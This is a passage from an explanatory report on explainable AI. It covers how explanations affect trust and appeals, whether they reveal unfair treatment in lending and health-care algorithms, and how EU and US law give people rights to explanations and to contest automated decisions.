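An explanation can also affect whether people accept a decision about themselves. A November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, describes a study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

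Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 on a seven-point scale without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 with an explanation of how the AI worked, and to 4.33 with an explanation of the recommendation. The researchers attribute the effect to people feeling that the procedure was fair and, above all, that they were respected. Feeling respected accounted for 61–72% of the link between explanations and trust.

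There is a good case that explanations are a benefit even when they make people less likely to appeal. Explaining a decision shows respect for the person who has to live with it, and someone who understands why they lost may be spared a slow, expensive and hopeless appeal. The same pattern exists without AI. Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak (2023) found that people who experienced a fair procedure trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest against the ruling than people who experienced an unfair one, at least if they didn't mainly blame outside causes for the outcome.

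But in that experiment, the procedure really was fairer for the people who trusted it more. According to ResponseSource, the Dublin researchers varied the explanation but not the quality of the ruling. Suppose 100 people lose their cases, 10 of them wrongly, and an explanation lowers the share who appeal from 60% to 40%, whether or not the ruling was correct. The courts then avoid 18 appeals that would have failed, but two people who should have won no longer appeal. A useful explanation would lead fewer people to appeal correct rulings and more people to appeal wrong ones.

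The general explanation of how the AI worked lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as the explanation of the recommendation, which lowered it by 0.93. A general explanation presumably gives people little evidence of whether the court decided their own case correctly. Most of the effect seems to come from receiving any explanation at all, so a court could get much of it with a polite but wrong one. The participants were only imagining a ruling, and someone who faces a real fine or prison sentence may be harder to reassure.

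### When checking is cheap

To check the highlights in a beer review, workers in Bansal and colleagues' study had to read the review, which was already their task. If checking an explanation takes as long as solving the problem, it saves no time, and people can either solve the problem themselves or accept the AI's answer unchecked. But if a lender's explanation lists two late payments with their dates, an officer can look them up in a minute, while reassessing the whole application might take twenty. Looking them up would expose an error in the records, but not a badly chosen weight in the model.

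Checking also has to give a different result when the advice is wrong. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested explanations that seem to meet both conditions. A chatbot made claims about event-sequence data (records of what happened in what order), each with a citation that opened a window showing the steps and results of the analysis. In two online experiments, people rated correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, when they had citations than when they had no explanation. Citations also helped people spot incorrect claims better than the program code did, presumably because the steps were easier to read. These results are ratings of accuracy, not decisions based on the claims.

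Harder explanations take people longer to use, even if they contain more information. Lago and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took 140% longer on average with elaborate diagrams called structured attention graphs than with ordinary heatmaps. After the designers added interactive arrows pointing out similar images, people responded 30% faster and were 30% more accurate.

Knowledge of the subject should help too, because people have to recognise when an explanation makes no sense. von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *Knowing (Not) to Know*. They paid domain experts to make predictions and let them hand any case over to an AI. Experts who first got an explanation of how the AI generally made its predictions judged their own ability better, handed over more cases, and chose those cases better. They used the explanation to decide whether to hand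 over a case, whereas the workers in Bansal and colleagues' study had to judge each piece of advice.

The 2024 meta-analysis also found that when people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI was 73% accurate both at judging hotel reviews and at classifying bird photographs. With its help, people's accuracy rose from 55% to only 69% on the reviews, and from 81% to 90% on the photographs. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. But experts don't always benefit from explanations, as the neurosurgeons' results show. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the network's output, and a neurosurgeon may already have examined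 them.

Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, think that people often get the wrong kind of explanation for their question. A refused applicant who wants to know what would change the decision needs a counterfactual, but may not know that counterfactuals exist. Vlases and Morrison propose that a language model take the question in ordinary words and pick the explanation method. This is plausible, but they have not yet tested it on users, and a pleasant conversation could make people trust the answers too easily. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* gives a reason to check for this.

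### Few tests on people

Most explanation methods are never tested in experiments like these. Suh and colleagues titled their 2025 paper *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed three leading conferences and found that 11% of papers claimed to include a user study. The figures differ partly because they cover different papers, and probably also because a user study doesn't have to test whether an explanation works.

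Even researchers who want explanations to be useful may not measure whether they are. Lago and colleagues propose that explanations in medical devices should be consistent, plausible, faithful to the model and useful to the reader. To demonstrate this framework, they applied two kinds of heatmap to 150 artificial mammograms, but they measured only the first three criteria. Usefulness is harder to measure because clinicians must do the task with and without the explanation, and the framework is partly meant to reduce the need for such studies.

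Who sees the explanations once a system is in use also matters. Bhatt and colleagues reported in 2020 that organisations mostly used explanations to help their own engineers find faults, and seldom showed them to the people affected. Debugging was still a common aim among the 34 researchers and practitioners Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed in 2026. But this may be changing in medicine. Lago and colleagues report that device makers increasingly want to include explanations for clinicians.

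Participants in the experiments usually had seconds or minutes to decide each case. The results are therefore directly relevant to a loan officer or a doctor with a long list of cases, but they are of little use for understanding debugging, where engineers have time to test an explanation.

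## Do explanations reveal unfair treatment?

People often want explanations so they can check a model for discrimination. If the features are understandable, a reviewer can see whether the model uses race, sex or a *proxy feature* that stands in for them, such as a surname or postcode. *Beyond XAI* (2023) reports that 26 of 28 sets of AI principles that address explainability also discuss fairness. The review *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) concludes that XAI "strongly supports" fairness. As one example, it cites a study of models that predicted juvenile reoffending, in which LIME showed that the models relied largely on static variables, which a young person can't change.

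Such a finding is useful, but a model can also treat groups unequally without using any feature that looks suspicious.

### Unequal approvals through postcode

Suppose 500 people from group A and 500 from group B apply for loans. The lender's model uses each applicant's district, North or South, but not their group. It approves 80% of applicants from North and 40% from South.

| | Live in North | Live in South | Approved | Approval rate |
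|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 100 | 320 + 40 = 360 | 72% |
| Group B | 100 | 400 | 80 + 160 = 240 | 48% |

Members of group B are only two-thirds as likely to get a loan. An attribution can give a share to postcode but not to group membership, which isn't one of the model's features. If the formula subtracts 1.2 for living in South, where half the applicants live, SHAP gives postcode a share of −0.6 for everyone from South, whichever group they belong to.

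A reviewer who knows where the two groups live would want to investigate this. But the share doesn't show why postcode helps to predict repayment. Perhaps South's main employer has closed, and people there really are more likely to default. Or perhaps the lender used to charge higher interest in South, and the higher payments caused the defaults in its records. Training could produce the same formula, and therefore the same SHAP share of −0.6, in both cases. Even if the risk is real, people can disagree about whether it is fair to refuse someone because of where they live.

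An explanation that gives race or sex zero importance doesn't show that a model is fair either. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) points out that giving a protected feature little importance is neither sufficient nor necessary for equal outcomes. It isn't sufficient because the model can use proxies such as postcode, and it isn't necessary because a model may need to know someone's group to judge them fairly. For example, some students can afford coaching and a second attempt at a college entrance test, so the same score can mean different things in different groups. A model that knows the group can allow for this. An explanation would reveal that the model uses a protected feature, but removing that feature might make its predictions less fair.

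### Process and outcomes

Explanations are a way to examine the *process* by which a model decides. Reviewers can also compare *outcomes* by group without examining the process. The simplest outcome test is *demographic parity*, which compares approval rates. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) note in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* that American anti-discrimination law treats a rate below four-fifths of the other group's as evidence of adverse impact. The lender's ratio is 48/72, or 67%, which is below that threshold.

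A model can pass an outcome test and still decide unfairly. If a lender refused 50 women in one city because they were women and 50 men in another because they were men, its overall approval rates for men and women could be equal, even though all 100 refusals were unfair. A faithful explanation of any of these refusals would reveal that the applicant's sex was the reason. In their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) call unfairness in a model's reasoning *procedural bias*.

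Outcome tests can also conflict with each other. Suppose 72% of group A and 48% of group B would repay, and the lender knew exactly who they were. If it lent only to those people, it would never refuse a good borrower from either group, but it would fail demographic parity. To decide whether that is unfair, a reviewer would need to know why the groups differ, and neither approval rates nor SHAP shares show this.

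Explanation methods can reveal one kind of unequal outcome that approval rates don't show. Two groups might have the same approval rate, but to be approved, a typical refused applicant might need 2,000 more in income in one group and 10,000 more in the other. Deck and colleagues describe research that measures such differences to assess the fairness of *recourse*. The lender could measure them by calculating a counterfactual for every refused applicant and comparing the results by group.

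### Predicting cost instead of illness

Researchers uncovered a well-known case of racial bias in health care by comparing outcomes. Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses, and use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of these tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital.

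The model's features included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

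The model underestimated how ill Black patients were because it was trained to predict the next year's medical costs. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% by predicted risk, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that this was because poverty, lower trust and discrimination reduced the care Black patients received.

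SHAP would probably not have exposed this. It might have shown that past costs and serious diagnoses raised the score, which sounds sensible. A readable additive model trained to predict cost could have had the same fault. The case is therefore less about whether the features were understandable than about whether the developer could justify how it trained the model. Even disclosing that the model was trained to predict cost might not have been enough, because this was standard practice, including at non-profit hospitals and government agencies. Finding the fault required data on patients' health.

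Obermeyer and colleagues measured the effect of the target by training three new models that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Training target | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
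| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The software's manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

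### Explanations that fit some groups better

A reviewer who uses a secondary model to check for unfairness assumes that it is about as unfair as the primary model. Suppose the lender's network approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and a decision tree agrees with it on 90% of each group. If the tree wrongly refuses men and wrongly approves women in all the cases where it disagrees with the network, it approves 50% of both groups and does not show the network's 20-point gap.

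Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved the general rule in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*:

(gap in the secondary model) − (gap in the primary model) = (average error for men) − (average error for women)

The gap is the approval rate for men minus the rate for women, and the error is the secondary model's output minus the primary model's. In the example, both sides equal −0.2. The 90% fidelity for each group doesn't show this, because fidelity doesn't measure the direction of the mistakes.

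Fidelity can also differ between groups. Balagopalan and colleagues measured it for LIME, SHAP, decision trees and additive models on four datasets. The largest difference was for a neural network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam. LIME's agreement with the network was 21.4 percentage points lower for the worst-served of five racial groups than for students overall. For a network that predicted income from census data, agreement differed by 20.6 points between men and women. On data about intensive care and reoffending, the gaps were at most 2.4 points. The group with the worst explanations was not always the smallest.

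SHAP had no gaps when it used all the features, because the shares it assigns to them add up to the model's output by design. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited the explanations to fewer features, as people often do to make explanations readable. Giving more weight to the cases LIME got wrong reduced its gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets, but rebalancing the groups did little to reduce gaps for decision trees on most datasets.

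Balagopalan and colleagues also simulated a law school admissions officer who relies on a model and its explanations. They estimate that, with about 60,000 applicants a year, unequal fidelity could lead to more than 200 wrong decisions. But no real officers took part, and the assumptions about how explanations affect decisions came from experiments on a different task, so the figure is only an illustration.

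### Noticing bias and correcting it

Even if an explanation is accurate for everyone, people still have to recognise any bias and respond to it sensibly. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) showed four styles of explanation to more than 160 online workers. Some styles made people more confident that a model was fair, and different styles exposed different problems.

Goyal and colleagues tested whether people also make fairer decisions. They asked 350 online participants to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a deliberately biased model. The applications came from Prosper, an American lending website, but the researchers added an invented gender or university to each. One model used gender directly, while the other used only the university and counted women's colleges against applicants. In each round of ten applicants, the model predicted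 that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction.

The charts helped people recognise that the gender model was unfair, but made no significant difference for the university model. With both models, the charts led people to accept fewer women, which made their own decisions less equal. One participant wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". The charts also raised accuracy, but partly because the researchers had built the data so that women repaid less often, which meant that agreeing with the bias tended to count as correct.

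Before the second round, the researchers told participants that the model had failed the four-fifths test, and told some of them which colleges had mostly female students. Participants who had the charts and both disclosures were better at recognising the university model's bias, and their decisions became more equal. But their decisions were not significantly more equal than those of people who had seen neither charts nor disclosures, so the disclosures seem mainly to have undone the harm from the charts. In every condition, people's decisions were fairer than the model's.

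Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) found a similar gap between recognising bias and correcting mistakes in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They asked 600 people to judge whether the subjects of 14 short biographies were professors or teachers. Two models gave identical advice, one using words relevant to the job, such as "faculty", and the other using words that predict gender, such as "husband" or "dance". The advice was wrong about six of the subjects, three female professors and three male teachers, so the mistakes followed stereotypes. Two groups of participants saw the words behind the advice, and a third saw no explanation.

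Explanations had no significant effect on accuracy. People who saw gendered words in the explanations rated the AI as less fair than those who saw job-related words. They also overruled it 4.5 percentage points more often, according to Gallaga in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the University of Texas. But they were no better at choosing which advice to overrule.

Participants' errors still became more equal between men and women. Suppose the AI wrongly labelled three female professors as teachers and correctly labelled three other women. A participant who overruled one label from each set would correct one error and add another, so accuracy would stay the same, but two female professors would be mislabelled instead of three. When the explanations showed job-related words, people followed the stereotyped advice more and their errors became less equal. The advice was the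 same in both cases, so people were reacting to how fair the explanation looked.

Obermeyer and colleagues' hospital study provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. Doctors there could consider for the programme any patient above the 55th percentile of risk. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score band. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band would have raised the share to 26.9%. The doctors, who saw information from patients' records but no explanation of the model, corrected only a small part of its bias.

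### Seven claims about explanations and fairness

Deck and colleagues reviewed 175 articles and sorted the articles' claims into seven types. The table pairs each type with a main objection from the review.

| Claim about XAI | Objection |
|---|---|
| It achieves fairness in general | Definitions of fairness conflict, and a fully transparent model can still be unfair |
| It lets people report whether a model is fair | Low importance for race or sex doesn't establish equal outcomes |
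| It lets people find the sources of unfairness | The answer depends on a definition of fairness that authors often leave unstated |
| It lets people reduce unfairness | Suppressing differences between groups can favour patterns that fit the majority |
| It helps people judge fairness | Explanations can mislead, and a review of outcomes may not need them |
| It makes people see a system as fairer | Perceived fairness can fall when people understand a bias |
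| It helps people apply their own idea of fairness | Misleading explanations can make people reject good advice or accept bad advice |

The evidence best supports a narrow version of the second claim, that explanations can reveal when a model directly uses a protected feature, as they did for Goyal and colleagues' gender model. The effect described in the sixth claim shouldn't always be a goal, because a good explanation of an unfair model ought to make people see it as less fair. Whoever produces the explanations can also choose ones that make an unfair model look fair.

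Deck and colleagues recommend treating XAI as one tool among many and specifying which method helps whom with which kind of fairness. In *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2020) matched the aims of AI policies to technical tools. They linked non-discrimination to tools that detect and reduce bias, not to explainability.

### What else a reviewer needs

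Popoola and Sheppard argue that nobody can establish whether explanations are fair from observational data without making assumptions about cause and effect. In the postcode example, a reviewer would have to find out whether high interest rates caused the defaults in South.

Detecting unfair treatment requires data on what happened to people, such as whether they repaid a loan and what interest they paid. Obermeyer and colleagues could detect bias in a healthcare algorithm because they had patients' diagnoses and laboratory results as well as their costs. A lender has a harder problem because it can't observe whether the people it refused would have repaid.

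The reviewer also needs to know who belongs to which group, and organisations often don't record this. The Prosper data doesn't include borrowers' gender because American lenders aren't allowed to consider it, so Goyal and colleagues had to invent it. A lender without such records can't use gender directly, but it also can't check whether its model approves fewer women.

Finally, the reviewer needs access to the model and to details of how the developer trained it. Obermeyer and colleagues note that outside researchers can often document a disparity but can only guess at its cause. With access, the reviewer could retrain the lender's model without postcode, or with a different target, and compare approval rates and errors by group. Explanations can save time by suggesting where to look first. Once the reviewer knows that the groups' approval rates are 72% and 48%, an explanation that attributes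 a large share of the model's output to postcode suggests starting there.

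## Do explanations make decision-makers answerable?

A reviewer who finds that a lender's model is unfair can do little unless somebody can make the lender respond. *Accountability* is a duty to give reasons for a decision to someone who can judge them and impose consequences. An explanation can supply the reasons, but it doesn't give anyone the power to judge them or impose consequences. A lender that sends a refused applicant a SHAP chart and ignores the reply has explained the refusal without being accountable for it.

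Accountability also fails when nobody can give reasons for a decision. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, opaque risk scores contributed to discriminatory treatment of families. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026), the authorities relied on the results because the "computer said so". Officials in that position have little to tell a court, even one that can overrule them.

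Sometimes the person who has to answer for a decision did not build the model. For *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed ten physicians about an imaginary system that recommends drug doses. The physicians thought their own clinical judgement was still the best protection for patients and for themselves. But they worried that in a busy hospital they and their colleagues would simply accept the AI's answer. A patient who came to harm could then sue a doctor who didn't know the reasons for the dose.

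### Recourse and contestability

The refused applicant from earlier examples has two late payments on record, and the lender's simple formula gives a 21% probability of repayment, below the required 50%. If the applicant accepts that the refusal was right, they need *recourse*, which is help getting a different result next time, such as advice to pay off a particular debt. If they think the refusal was a mistake, they need *contestability*, the ability to challenge a wrong decision and have it reversed.

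Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that recourse and contestability require different information. Recourse depends on features that people can change, such as savings, while a challenge often depends on features they can't change, such as race or age, because lenders are often forbidden to use those. A lender also loses nothing by advising an applicant to save more, but evidence of a mistake could damage its reputation or make it liable.

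Recourse can therefore be the wrong remedy when the decision was bad. For example, someone might follow good advice and spend a year paying off debts to make up for late payments that belong to another customer.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers how organisations use personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. For decisions based on contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A right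 to an "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but isn't binding.

Two disputes about credit scores reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

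The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law. SCHUFA would not have to explain the decision because it hadn't made one, and the lender couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU closed this gap by ruling that producing a score is an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply with Article 22 then falls on the credit agency and not just on the lender. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22. The ruling came more than five years after OQ complained to the regulator.

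The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) dealt with the content of the explanation. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but it also sent her information that showed a very good credit standing.

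An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not told CK enough. The agency provided nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had met its obligation. CK went to court again. An expert appointed by that court listed the minimum information she would need, including the data used, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different people get the same value. To let her check the answers, the expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

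The CJEU put more weight on whether the person assessed could understand the answer. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release on the judgment, states that the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Sending them the algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. It may be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

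The word "actually" seems to require an explanation to be faithful to the model, so a readable surrogate that misdescribed the model would presumably fail. The Court also limited trade secrets as a defence. An organisation that wants to withhold information on this ground must show that information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. National law can't exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule, as Austrian law had done.

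Two newer EU laws add to these rights. The revised Consumer Credit Directive applies from 20 November 2026. It covers any credit assessment that *involves* automated processing of personal data, so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee approve each result. Under Article 18(8), consumers can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their own view and request a review.

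Article 86 of the AI Act covers other significant decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems, for example in hiring. It entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, but the article applies only where no other EU law already provides the right. Górski concludes that consumer credit therefore falls under the directive. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Because Article 86 depends on which systems count as high-risk, the postponement could delay the right in practice.

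### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. But the official commentary allows a lender to name a factor, such as length of residence, without explaining how it counted against the applicant. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lets people who are refused because of a credit report get a free copy and dispute errors in it.

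The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied the duty to give reasons to complex algorithms in two circulars. The first, from 2022, stated that a lender can't omit reasons because its model is too opaque. The second, from 2023, warned lenders not to pick a reason from the sample form if it wasn't the real one. The CFPB withdrew both in May 2025. The Act and Regulation B still require lenders to give specific reasons, but lenders now have less official guidance on how to do so with an opaque model.

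Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, which also covered decisions about jobs and housing. Under it, people would get the principal reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. The state postponed that law before it took effect, and a newer act, SB 26-189, is due to start in January 2027.

Few of these rules deal with how a model learned from its data. One exception is a German provision quoted in the SCHUFA judgment. It lets companies use a score only if a scientifically recognised statistical method shows that the data behind it are relevant to the prediction, and it bars scores based on addresses alone. The German court seriously doubted that this provision was compatible with Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 11 of the AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' design, logic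 and performance, but for the authorities, not the people affected.

| Rule | What it requires | Understandable features? | Transparent learning process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Information on which data the organisation used and how | Yes | Little |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention and a chance to contest | No | No |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | An explanation and, on request, a review | Yes | Little |
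| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Yes | No |
| AI Act, Article 11 | Technical documentation | No | Yes |
| German scoring rule | Relevant data and a recognised method | No | Yes |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Specific principal reasons | Partly | No |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Principal reasons, correction of data and an appeal | Partly | No |

Applicants mostly get information about features, while regulators get information about the learning process. This division is sensible because few applicants could check how a lender trained its network, but it protects applicants only if regulators actually check.

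### What would prove the decision wrong?

A right to contest a refusal is of little use without evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues ask which evidence should make a lender reverse a decision by the lender's own standards. They distinguish between the decision the lender made and two kinds of correct decision:

- *Actual decision*: approve if p̂(x̃) > τ
- *Epistemically correct decision*: approve if p(x) > τ
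- *Normatively correct decision*: approve if the applicant would in fact repay

τ is the lender's threshold, here 50%. p̂(x̃) is the model's estimate of the probability of repayment, based on the recorded features x̃, which may contain errors. p(x) is the true probability for people with the applicant's real features x. A decision is *epistemically contestable* if it differs from the epistemically correct one, and *normatively contestable* if it differs from the normatively correct one. "Normative" refers here to the lender's own aim of lending to people who will repay, whether or not that aim is morally right.

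Suppose 30% of people with a loan applicant's features repay, and this applicant would have been one of them. Refusing the loan is then epistemically correct but normatively wrong. Lenders accept some mistakes of this kind whenever they choose an approval threshold.

Freiesleben and colleagues also define two weaker faults. A decision is *somewhere contestable* if the model makes an epistemically wrong decision about the applicant or someone with similar features. A model is *somewhere inaccurate* if its estimate is wrong for someone similar. Nearly every model is inaccurate somewhere, so such an inaccuracy is a poor reason to reverse a particular decision.

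Their main result is that common explanations can establish only these weaker faults, even when people interpret them with sound common sense. A counterfactual can conflict with the expectation that very similar people get the same decision, and a LIME explanation can conflict with the expectation that a feature such as income affects the decision in only one direction. Anchors, a method that finds a short rule under which the model's decision almost never changes for similar inputs, can conflict with people's views on what is enough reason to grant a loan.

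They illustrate this with a decision tree trained on 800 German loans and tested on another 200. The tree rejected an applicant who asked for 1,344, but would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight, which implies that asking for more money made the applicant a better risk. The model is clearly flawed. The researchers had let the tree grow without limit, and it was correct on only 68% of test cases, while approving everyone would have been correct on 70%. But the absurd explanation doesn't show whether the applicant should have got the smaller loan or been refused the larger one.

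In a simpler case, suppose each applicant has a rating between 0 and 1 that equals their true probability of repayment. The model's estimate is twice the rating up to 0.5, and falls back towards 0 for higher ratings. An applicant with a rating of 0.2 gets an estimate of 40% and is refused. The counterfactual is a rating of 0.26, which gets an estimate of 52% and an approval. The applicant can fairly object that two such similar people should get the same decision. But their true probabilities are 20% and 26%, so the lender should refuse both, and the model's mistake is to approve the applicant rated 0.26.

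LIME has the same limitation. For someone with a rating of 0.6, it would correctly report that a higher rating lowers the model's estimate, which is absurd. Yet the approval is correct, because the estimate is 80% and the true probability is 60%.

### One refusal, three challenges

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision: incorrect data, disagreement between equally good models, and relevant facts that the model ignored. The applicant with two late payments could try to challenge the decision with all three.

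An applicant who challenges a refusal because of incorrect data has to show both the error and its effect on the decision. Suppose both late payments belong to someone else with the same name. With the corrected record, the lender's formula gives 57% instead of 21%, so the applicant should get the loan. If only one of them is wrong, the result is 38% and the refusal stands. The applicant's argument assumes that the model is right about the corrected data, but a lender could hardly deny that without casting doubt on its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to show applicants the data they used and let them try a limited number of alternative inputs.

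**Disagreement between models.** Now suppose the records are correct, but the lender uses its neural network instead of the formula. It trains 100 networks by the same procedure with different random choices, and 60 refuse the applicant while 40 approve. If approval is epistemically correct, 60 networks are wrong, and if refusal is correct, 40 are. A network picked at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this applicant. In general,

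probability of an epistemically wrong decision ≥ the smaller of (share that approve, share that refuse)

Freiesleben and colleagues suggest telling applicants this figure. The networks should be a random sample of good models, chosen without regard to the applicant, so that nobody can pick the ones that give a convenient answer. The bound can show that the lender has weak grounds for a refusal, which is a good reason for a person to look at the case again. It can't show that the refusal is more likely wrong than right, because it can't exceed 50%.

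A model can neglect relevant evidence. Suppose the applicant paid late only because a bank's computer failed, and can prove it, but the model has no feature for this. Perhaps 21% of people with two late payments and similar finances repay, but 70% repay among those whose payments were late for this reason. The refusal is then wrong given all the evidence, although it is correct given the model's features. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that considering extra evidence never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions, as long as the predictions use that evidence as well as possible.

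But lenders will rarely have a figure like the 70%, so an employee has to judge the applicant's argument. Applicants will also tend to submit only evidence that helps them, and the employee needs to allow for this.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give people access to all three kinds of evidence. The right to express a point of view would cover neglected facts, and under Recital 71, organisations should use appropriate statistical methods and correct inaccurate data. This is an interpretation, and its most ambitious part concerns disagreement between models. Training and checking many networks costs money, and letting applicants query a model could reveal trade secrets. The researchers reply that the right to contest could be meaningless without such evidence, and that lenders who can't provide it perhaps shouldn't automate the decision.

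### Mistakes that counterfactuals can expose

Huang and Grote are somewhat more optimistic about counterfactuals, partly because they use a lower standard. They ask whether an explanation can reveal a possibility of error serious enough to trigger a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify reversing the decision. Huang and Grote also include discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out.

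Counterfactuals are most useful against direct discrimination. "If you had been white, you would have got an interview" may be enough to justify a challenge, even if a smaller change to something else would also have got the person an interview. In other cases the person needs more evidence. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skill service jobs because of personality tests. A counterfactual could have confirmed that better test results would have got him an interview, but he would still have had to show that his illness had affected the results and was irrelevant to the work.

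A counterfactual can also show that a generally sound pattern doesn't fit a particular person. In an invented example, a model predicts that a man called Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, but it would not have predicted this if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the pattern is reasonable. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see that the pattern doesn't apply to him.

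Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in the data. If a bank has recorded the wrong debt ratio, the applicant might notice the error when told that a lower ratio would have been enough for approval, but the bank might report a counterfactual about income instead. Huang and Grote recommend simply showing people their records.

The main difficulty is that many counterfactuals are true at once, and the lender chooses which to reveal. It could tell a rejected applicant about income and not mention race. Checking every possibility takes a lot of work, because a model might discriminate only against a combination, such as women who aren't white. With ten yes-or-no features that the lender is forbidden to use, there are 1,023 combinations to test.

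Huang and Grote therefore propose letting applicants choose several questions to put to the model. The number has to be limited because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information. Caseworkers with legal and technical knowledge would help applicants decide what to ask. But this method can't directly test for racial discrimination if race isn't one of the model's inputs.

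### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

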